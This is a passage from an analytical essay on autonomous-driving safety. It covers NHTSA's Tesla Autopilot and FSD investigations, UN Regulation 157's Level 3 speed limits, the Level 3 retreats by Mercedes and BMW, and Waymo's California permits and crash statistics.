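NHTSA then compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot was easy to engage and steered confidently on nearly any road. If the driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Its central finding was that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. The design might have been tolerable if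 Tesla had either limited Autopilot to easy roads or made sure drivers were watching.

The analysis shows that drivers in these crashes were often not paying attention when they needed to intervene, though Tesla's whole argument relied on driver attention as the safeguard. It doesn't show that Autopilot makes crashes more frequent, because the investigators started from crashes and had no reliable count of the miles driven without one, and people who steer for themselves also hit things they had plenty of time to see.

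No one knew how many Autopilot crashes there had been. Tesla gets data from a crashed car only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and mostly only if the crash sets off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had never reported to the company. Most other carmakers had even less information and waited for customers to file claims, so a simple count of reports would have made Tesla look worse than its competitors partly because it had more data. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a count.

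### The recall, and whether it worked

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. Tesla conceded in the filing that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall to resolve the investigation.

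The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, and turns all of it off if the driver overrides the steering
- stricter checks on the driver near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the car has repeatedly locked out for inattention
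- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models

None of the five stops a driver from using Autosteer on an unsuitable road. Tesla's recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, assured owners that the remedy did not disable the feature. The remedy strengthened supervision, which was half of what the NTSB had asked for six years earlier, but left the conditions of use unchanged.

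On the day NHTSA closed its original investigation, EA22002, it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024, RQ24009). It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including all three types of crash from the original investigation. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, reports that the agency's testers covered the cabin camera and found that the warnings began at the same point before and after the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and the testers could switch it on and off while driving.

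Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show that the update failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash and only a few months had passed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, but the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether the update reduced crashes.

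### Tesla's case and its crash rates

Tesla answers its critics by saying that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes a statement in which the company argued that its customers are "far safer" when they can judge for themselves when to use Autopilot, and that the system makes every class of road safer if drivers use it properly. Tesla cited its own figures for the last quarter of 2022 of one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every 1.4 million miles in Teslas without it.

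If the comparison were fair, restricting Autopilot to freeways would lead to more deaths, and the NTSB's recommendation would be a mistake. The comparison is fair in some respects. Both figures come from Teslas, so the cars should be similar in age and build. Tesla also says it counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the last five seconds before impact, so handing over to the driver at the last moment doesn't improve Autopilot's record.

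The main trouble is the mix of roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, because there are no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming cars, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a Tesla crashes 0.2 times per million miles on freeways and once per million miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 95% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, its crash rate is

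0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24 per million miles

or one crash every 4.2 million miles. If only 30% of the other miles are on freeways, the rate without Autopilot is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 per million miles

or one every 1.3 million. The road mix alone has produced a gap nearly as large as the one Tesla published. The true mix may be less extreme, but the figures can't distinguish a system that prevents crashes from one that people use where crashes are rare. The traffic researcher Noah Goodall (2023) estimated the effect from other data on American driving, and found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared after he adjusted for the type of road and the age of the driver.

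Tesla's definition of a crash can also skew its safety comparisons. Tesla generally counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. This does little harm when it compares Teslas with Teslas, but it has also compared its figures with national statistics, which include many crashes without an airbag deployment. If all police-reported crashes count for the general public and only the 18% in which an airbag deploys count for Tesla, its cars will look about five and a half times safer than they are.

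NHTSA itself once read too much into crash statistics. In January 2017, when it closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot, it reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after Autosteer was installed. The consulting firm Quality Control Systems obtained the data through a lawsuit and showed in 2019 that only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records. Among those cars, the crash rate had risen by 59%. They were not a representative sample, so neither figure shows whether Autosteer made crashes more or less frequent.

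A properly adjusted figure could show that supervised Autopilot is safer than unassisted driving on the same roads, which would be a good reason to allow it there. But like any record of supervised use, it would not show how well the software would drive without supervision.

Tesla also claims a benefit from the size of its deployment. In one post, it noted that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, while its fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes, and inferred that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. The fleet's size is a strong advantage, because a small launch misses rare hazards, and few companies can collect examples as quickly or send a correction to two million cars without a workshop visit. It is much weaker evidence that FSD can react safely to all of those hazards. When a car encounters one, engineers get a recording, but they still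 have to notice it, fix the fault and check the fix. Tesla can also widen the scope overnight through the channel it uses to send corrections.

### Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and red lights

The later investigations of FSD, which attempts far more than Autopilot, raise the same questions. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD because the software could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane or roll past a stop sign, according to the recall notice *Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023).

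In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it told Tesla that the drivers may not have realised they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. That possibility weakens Tesla's reply to the NTSB, which relied on drivers to make that choice.

By March 2026 the case covered nine crashes, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the case covered about 3.2 million cars. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla had added software meant to detect when they can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the warning came immediately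 before impact or not at all. Tesla had developed an update and judged that it might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The agency also learned that Tesla could not consistently identify such crashes because of limitations in its internal data and labels, so there may have been others. A company that cites the size of its fleet as evidence needs to be able to identify its own failures. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened a separate audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, despite a federal order requiring carmakers to report them (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

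In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. The agency quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they were accurate. Musk had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and when an owner asked about texting while FSD drove, he replied that it was possible depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla's design relies on drivers to respect the system's limits, but Musk was telling them that there were hardly any. The agency also asked why Tesla had changed its poor-visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

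A second investigation, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations by Teslas on FSD. Condon and Ott (2025), in *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*, counted 58 incidents in which the cars reportedly ran red lights, drove on the wrong side of the road or broke other rules, with nearly two dozen injuries. In six of them, according to NHTSA, the car entered an intersection against a red light and crashed. The investigation was still active in March 2026 (CBT News, *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*). In June NHTSA opened another, after a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies he was using driver assistance, though his account doesn't establish what the software did.

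Some inquiries have ended in Tesla's favor. In July 2026 the agency closed a four-year-old investigation of 695,000 cars that braked unexpectedly, because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Three months earlier it had dropped an investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars, with no injuries. The feature failed fairly often, but the damage was minor because it moves cars slowly and over short distances, which is how a restricted launch should work.

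### Robotaxi without a monitor

In Austin, Tesla gradually removed the person on whom its earlier argument depended. Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language *Driverless Robotaxi Service Unlocked Across Austin*, reports that Tesla offered the first public rides without a monitor in January 2026 and extended them to the whole metropolitan area by June, using only about 20 such cars. Musk had hoped for a fleet of 500 by the end of 2025, but said he was waiting for a new version of FSD before expanding. So for some months Tesla loosened its supervision and geographic limits but kept the number of cars very small, which limited the harm a mistake could do.

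The service then grew quickly. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors. On September 3, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put rival Waymo's lead at 200 million miles.

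A million miles of driving provides little evidence about serious harm. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would exclude only death rates above 3 per million miles, about 275 times the rate for American drivers. It provides slightly more evidence about ordinary crashes, because human drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes in that distance, but a comparison with such a small expected count is still very rough.

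The earlier record does not fill the gap either. The 17 known crashes of the Austin fleet that Liu cites, from July 2025 to April 2026, all happened with a monitor on board, and the billions of miles on FSD had a driver at the wheel. A count of how often those people had to step in would be more informative, but Tesla announced the removal of the monitors without stating any intervention or crash rate that the software had to meet first.

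Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported that by October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Robotaxis speed in active school zones, and that it put the fleet at about 1,000 cars. The allegation is unproven. But if a supervised car sped past a school, the driver could correct the error by braking, and the correction would not show up in a crash rate.

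## Traffic-jam autopilots: a legal speed limit raised faster than the products

Tesla left the choice of road to the driver, but a United Nations regulation for more automated cars requires the car itself to limit where the system can be used. UN Regulation 157 covers "automated lane keeping systems", which drive at Level 3, so the driver may look away from the road. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020 by 42 votes to none, with one abstention, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. It took effect in January 2021.

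The original version allowed the system to drive at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) in a single lane, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes this version as primarily a traffic jam assistant. Delegates therefore loosened human supervision but kept the conditions of use very tight. Some limits were set for reasons other than safety; delegates left out vans and trucks, for example, to meet their timetable.

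### What the car has to prove

According to the amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The car has to stop behind a stationary vehicle and avoid hitting a car in front that brakes as hard as it can. For a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane, there is a formula. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters its lane, the time to impact is more than

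v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the braking distance at 6 m/s², v² / (2 × 6), divided by v. It is the shortest time to impact at which braking that hard still prevents a collision. The second term is a short delay for reacting. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. In situations that the specific rules don't cover, the car has to do at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver.

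The manufacturer must show all this to a technical service, an organisation that tests vehicles for the approval authority. The service examines the safety design and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The car also needs a recorder that logs every activation, handover and detected collision.

### Ten seconds to take over

The car monitors whether the driver is available, not whether they are watching the road. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls, and counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. The driver can watch a film under this rule, but can't sleep or leave the seat.

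When the car approaches its exit, loses the lane markings or detects a fault, it issues a "transition demand". Any film on the car's own screen stops, and the car gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration. The warning intensifies within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car can begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, the car can begin this manoeuvre at once.

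The system normally has to keep driving during those ten seconds. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires the car's sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in less than three seconds. At 130 km/h, the minimum is 150 metres, which takes about four seconds. A driver who has been watching a film is therefore little help with a sudden hazard at either speed. In the harm formula, the catch rate c is close to zero for the first few seconds, so safety depends on the software and on how difficult the conditions are.

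### What a limit of 60 km/h buys

The regulation describes the 60 km/h limit as a first step, and some simple physics shows why low speed was a sensible place to start. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of

v² / (2 × a)

to stop. The regulation bases its sensor requirements on braking at 5 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the car needs about 28 metres. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, it needs about 130 metres. The speed has slightly more than doubled, but the braking distance has grown 4.7 times, as has the energy of any impact.

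| Speed | Braking distance | Sensor range required | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 46 m | 1.1 seconds |
| 95 km/h | 70 m | 82.5 m | 0.5 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 150 m | 0.5 seconds |

The last column is the sensor range minus the braking distance, converted into seconds at that speed. The faster car must detect obstacles more than three times as far away, yet it has half as long to recognise them before it must start braking. Half a second is plenty for a computer that identifies the obstacle immediately, but it leaves little time for one that is unsure at first. The car could still brake harder in an emergency.

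A car with only the 46-metre range would be dangerous at 130 km/h. Even if it braked at 5 m/s² as soon as it detected a stationary vehicle, it would still hit that vehicle at about 105 km/h. On a slippery road that halves the braking rate, the stopping distance from 130 km/h would double to about 260 metres, so the regulation requires the system to slow down when grip or visibility is poor.

Low speed also makes the fallback safer. A car that stops in its lane is a serious hazard on a fast-moving motorway, but in a traffic jam it is a nuisance, because the drivers behind it are already going slowly.

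### Germany asks for 130

In September 2020, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, three months after delegates had agreed on 60 km/h and four months before the regulation took effect. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, both based in Germany, were developing Level 3 systems at the time.

The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* show that most European countries, China and South Korea broadly supported the increase. Switzerland opposed it, partly because it was already revising its traffic rules on the assumption of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it either. In February 2021, the French expert backed the work but noted that the drafting group had not discussed some important details, including braking rates and tyres. Owners replace tyres, so a car may not always brake as well as it did in the approval test.

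The forum adopted the amendment in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. Driving Vision News reported that the amendment built on experience in various countries since 2020. That experience can't have included much customer use. Honda had leased a small number of Level 3 cars in Japan, and Mercedes, according to Basic Tutorials, had begun selling its system only in mid-May 2022, weeks before the vote. Neither company's system could drive the car above 60 km/h. Carmakers may have had test results at higher speeds, but the session reports describe a debate about technical requirements and mention no results from cars in use.

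The requirements for higher speeds were substantial. A system may go above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place, such as the hard shoulder. The required sensor range rises with speed, and the technical service checks it. The drafters also added rules on safe following distances and wrong-way drivers, and a second model of how a careful human would react. However, the rule on avoiding pedestrians is weaker at higher speeds. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view, but above that speed it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

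Automatic lane changes brought a new risk, and FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, argued in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcycle safety should have the highest priority in them. When the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Some cars and motorcycles go faster than 160 km/h on the stretches of German motorway with no speed limit.

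Regulators wanted evidence about each car at its new speed, but they accepted tests in place of a service record, much as the FAA did with the Boeing 777. The quality of the tests mattered more for Level 3 cars than for the 777, because the cars had no close predecessors whose failures engineers could study.

The guidance for deciding which collisions are preventable looks like a weak part of those tests. The regulation offers two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver for this purpose. If the model driver can't avoid a crash, the approval authority may decide that the car doesn't have to avoid it either. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) had compared the models using recordings of ordinary motorway traffic, but not crashes or near-crashes.

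*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the models on 38 near-crashes from a study of American drivers. In each, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers simulated these events with each model reacting in place of the driver. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The second braked much earlier than the drivers did, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

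The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it includes only incidents in which they avoided a crash, and excludes distracted drivers. But only three of the 685 incidents in the original pool were crashes, so leaving them out can't explain much of the difference. The sample also excluded cut-ins at very low speeds, such as those in traffic jams, so the results apply mainly to the faster driving that the amendment allowed, where a benchmark that brakes too late would set too low a standard.

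### From 100 Hondas to Drive Pilot

Honda was the first company to provide customers with a Level 3 car. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend sedans in Japan with a system that drove in congested expressway traffic at up to about 50 km/h. Fortune (2021) described the Legend as a rare exception in a market where the most advanced features still needed constant supervision. Honda stopped making the model soon afterwards. The fleet was too small to reveal much about rare failures.

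Germany approved Mercedes's system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. Mercedes brought it to the United States in 2023, under permits from Nevada and California. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the system worked there only on specific highway sections, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. It also needed another vehicle to follow, according to EVMagz. American owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it.

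Germany had allowed these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h since January 2023, but Drive Pilot stayed at 60 for another two years. Mercedes then raised its limit to 95 km/h, using only half of the additional 70 km/h that the law allowed. Auto Futures reported that existing owners could get the upgrade free and that their cars needed no new parts, so the original sensors and brakes must have been better than a traffic-jam system required.

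Even at 95 km/h, the car was only slightly faster than the trucks on a German motorway, so a driver who wanted to travel at normal speed still had to drive manually.

### Withdrawal in 2026

In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, its flagship sedan. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company had "temporarily scrapped" it. Mercedes still planned a successor at that point, and its representatives told WardsAuto that engineers would work on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and a driverless Level 4 system.

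By November, Mercedes had changed its plan. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said it would concentrate on supervised Level 2 systems and then skip to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. The Chinese-language *Mercedes Abandons Level 3 Automated Driving*, by Kuai Keji (2026), quotes him as saying that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' actual needs. Mercedes had also removed Drive Pilot from the updated EQS, the only other model that offered it.

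BMW also decided to drop its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make the technology profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but then shelved it without ever selling it.

They gave commercial reasons. The firm Mobility Global, in an analysis cited in Kuai Keji's *Three Car Giants Retreat Together* (2026), blamed a narrow operating range, high costs and infrequent use. TechSpot adds that Luminar, which supplied laser sensors for Drive Pilot, went bankrupt. A carmaker offering a Level 3 system must also take responsibility for the driving, which raises its testing costs and legal risk.

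Some invented numbers show how quickly a set of sensible limits can reduce a product's value. Suppose an American owner drives 300 hours a year, 40% of them on highways where the system works. A quarter of that highway time is in slow traffic, and 60% of the slow traffic comes in clear daylight. The system is then available for

300 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 18 hours a year

At $2,500, that is about $139 an hour, excluding hardware. Each limit has a good safety reason, but their effects multiply.

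For a time, Mercedes tried to make its Level 3 system worth buying by widening the conditions in which it worked. Raising the system's top speed to 95 km/h did not solve the problem, and a much larger increase would have meant more testing and liability for a product that few people were buying. The product disappeared even though the law permitted expansion and the company had planned for it, which shows that scope does not always expand once a product is on the market. Price mattered as much as the narrow conditions, since a cheap traffic-jam system might have sold well enough to survive.

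With the replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, Mercedes has tightened human supervision so that drivers can use the system in many more conditions. It can change lanes, turn and respond to traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and is responsible for what happens. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system* reports that Mercedes planned to introduce it in German cities from the end of 2026.

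That may or may not be safer. An attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes, but automation complacency makes that attention unreliable. The carmaker's incentives have also changed. Mercedes had accepted responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was driving, which gave it a strong reason to limit the system to easy conditions. With a supervised system, more of that responsibility falls on the customer, so the company risks less by allowing it on difficult roads.

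## Waymo: from one suburb to freeways and back

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, already carries passengers at Level 4, the driverless level that Mercedes hopes to reach after 2030. It has repeatedly expanded its cars' operational design domain since 2017, but in November 2026 California removed freeways from it.

### One place at a time

Waymo's cars first drove with an employee behind the wheel, ready to take over. In late 2017 Waymo sent out cars with nobody in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area, around the suburb of Chandler, where the streets are wide and it seldom rains. Waymo (2017) called this "unlocking" an area, as opposed to running a car along a single fixed route.

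| Step | When | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Test rides without a driver, part of the Phoenix area | late 2017 | driving with safety drivers; Arizona required no special permit |
| Driverless rides for the public, around Chandler | October 2020 | paid rides with safety drivers, then driverless rides for a small group |
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | August 2023 | rides with safety drivers, then free driverless rides; approval from two state agencies |
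| Paid driverless rides in Los Angeles | 2024 | free rides for invited users; both agencies' approval of the new area |
| Freeway rides in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | November 2025 | more than a year of freeway rides for employees |
| Freeway rides in Miami, then Austin | 2026 | freeway service in the first three areas |

When Waymo entered a new city, it usually tightened supervision again. It had already removed the driver in Chandler when it started in San Francisco, but it began there with employees behind the wheel and removed them later. On freeways it instead limited who could ride, starting with its own staff. Waymo therefore had some evidence from each new condition before it sold rides to the public there.

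The early steps were also slow. Waymo's cars took until early 2023 to cover their first million miles without a driver, a distance Tesla's Robotaxis reached in September 2026. In Waymo's first million miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. The record at that point came from city driving. According to 9to5Google, a third of the miles were on what Waymo called higher-speed roads, meaning 36 to 45 mph.

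### California's permits

In California, a driverless car may operate only within limits that the company declares and the state approves. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means commercial use. The company's application describes the limits, including the area, the types of road, the top speed and the weather. The company must also certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside those limits. To expand them, it has to apply for an amendment and wait for approval.

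Waymo received the state's first permit to test without a safety driver in October 2018. Hawkins (2018) reported that Waymo would stay within five towns around its headquarters, an area it said it knew well, and would notify any new community before asking the DMV for permission to expand.

The California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Waymo and its rival Cruise in September 2021, but a company also needs authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to run a commercial passenger service. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* lists an active DMV deployment permit among the requirements.

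In November 2025, the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV had previously restricted the company to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south. Waymo then sent the CPUC the approval letter, a description of the new domain and a map, and asked it to act on the corresponding updates. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego.

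Under this system, the car itself has to stay within the limit, which is what the National Transportation Safety Board asked of Tesla. The system is not an evidence gate, however, because the rules under which Waymo expanded required descriptions, tests and certifications but set no crash or error rate that a company had to achieve before driving on a new type of road. California updated the rules in spring 2026, and Sierra Daily News reports that they now include stricter readiness criteria, more data reporting and more enforcement tools.

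Like Mercedes in Germany, Waymo moved more slowly than the law allowed. The DMV's 2018 testing permit already covered highways with 65 mph limits, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), but Waymo waited another seven years before taking the public on freeways.

Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, lost a regulator's trust after a crash in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video the company first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations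 nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding of the taxi business in December 2024.

A regulator can withdraw permission to operate in one risky condition and leave the rest of a permit in place only if it trusts the data about the rest. The DMV did not trust Cruise's data enough to do that in 2023, but its action on Waymo in 2026 was much narrower than its action on Cruise.

### The record on city streets

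According to the crash statistics that Waymo regularly updates online, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 crashes instead of an expected 1,024.

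Waymo counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, from the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights the human figure toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, then raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

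Human drivers' crash rates vary widely between cities, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for a service in a handful of them. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. The gap can be wider for fatal crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) cites company research in which the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 8.4 times higher in Memphis than in Boston.

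The allowance for unreported crashes is easier to question, since it raises the human crash rate by almost half. But without it, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

The reductions vary by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorted crashes into eleven types when Waymo's total stood at 56.7 million miles, and the company's page now applies the same approach to the larger total. These are the main types of injury crash:

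| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

This pattern makes sense because a car that obeys traffic lights and has no drunk driver should have few intersection or single-vehicle crashes, but it can do much less to prevent a person from driving into it from behind.

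The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked the claim using its own method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put the reduction in crashes that a person would typically report to the police at 68%. According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads involving automated cars from several companies and judged that 22% were serious enough to report. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. IIHS compared them with crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. It also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often.

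The result relies on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would have reported. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) points out that crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS wants better federal data, and its president limited the conclusion to driverless cars operating "on a limited scale". Still, Waymo's true crash rate would match that of human drivers only if the researchers had missed about two-thirds of its relevant crashes.

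CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) raised another objection, that Waymo might look less impressive next to new cars with modern safety aids. Waymo's page responds with research done with the insurer Swiss Re on insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The comparison group therefore seems to matter little, although Waymo took part in the research. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on city streets.

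### How much of it was on freeways

The rule of three gives the distance that a fleet must drive without a single event to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse than human drivers. The human rates here are Waymo's own figures for injuries and the death rate from Kalra and Paddock's RAND report:

| Event | Human rate | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
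| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

Waymo's total in June 2026 was almost exactly the 275 million miles in the last row. But the rule applies only to a record with no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been involved in some. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo didn't cause that crash, but the company counts crashes regardless of fault. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths.

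That applies to all roads together. On its page, Waymo says only that it has "limited miles" on freeways, and it makes no separate comparison with human drivers there. Its cars drove about 82 million miles in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles in the first half of 2026, based on the difference between the totals on the current page and an earlier version. Freeway rides were available for less than five of those six months. If a fifth of the distance was on freeways, which is only a guess, the cars drove about 16 million freeway miles.

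Even 16 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national average. The right benchmark would be lower than that average, because American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

The overall injury rate reveals just as little about freeways. On the same guess, freeways account for 6% of Waymo's total. Suppose that its cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on streets and three times as many, 1.8, on freeways. If the published total includes both, the combined rate would be

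0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 1.8 = 0.67 per million miles

which is exactly the rate that Waymo reports. Its cars could therefore be three times as dangerous on freeways as on streets, and the reduction would still be 82%.

Freeways have no intersections and hardly any pedestrians, so they may well be easier for software to drive than city streets most of the time. But speeds are higher, and some freeway hazards, such as a row of cones closing a fast lane at night, are rare in a city.

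Supporters of faster expansion point out that delay also leads to deaths. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety officials complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a separate RAND study, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than humans prevents more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones. This is a good argument for driverless taxis on city streets, but applying it to freeways assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers there, which is the point in dispute.

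### Construction zones

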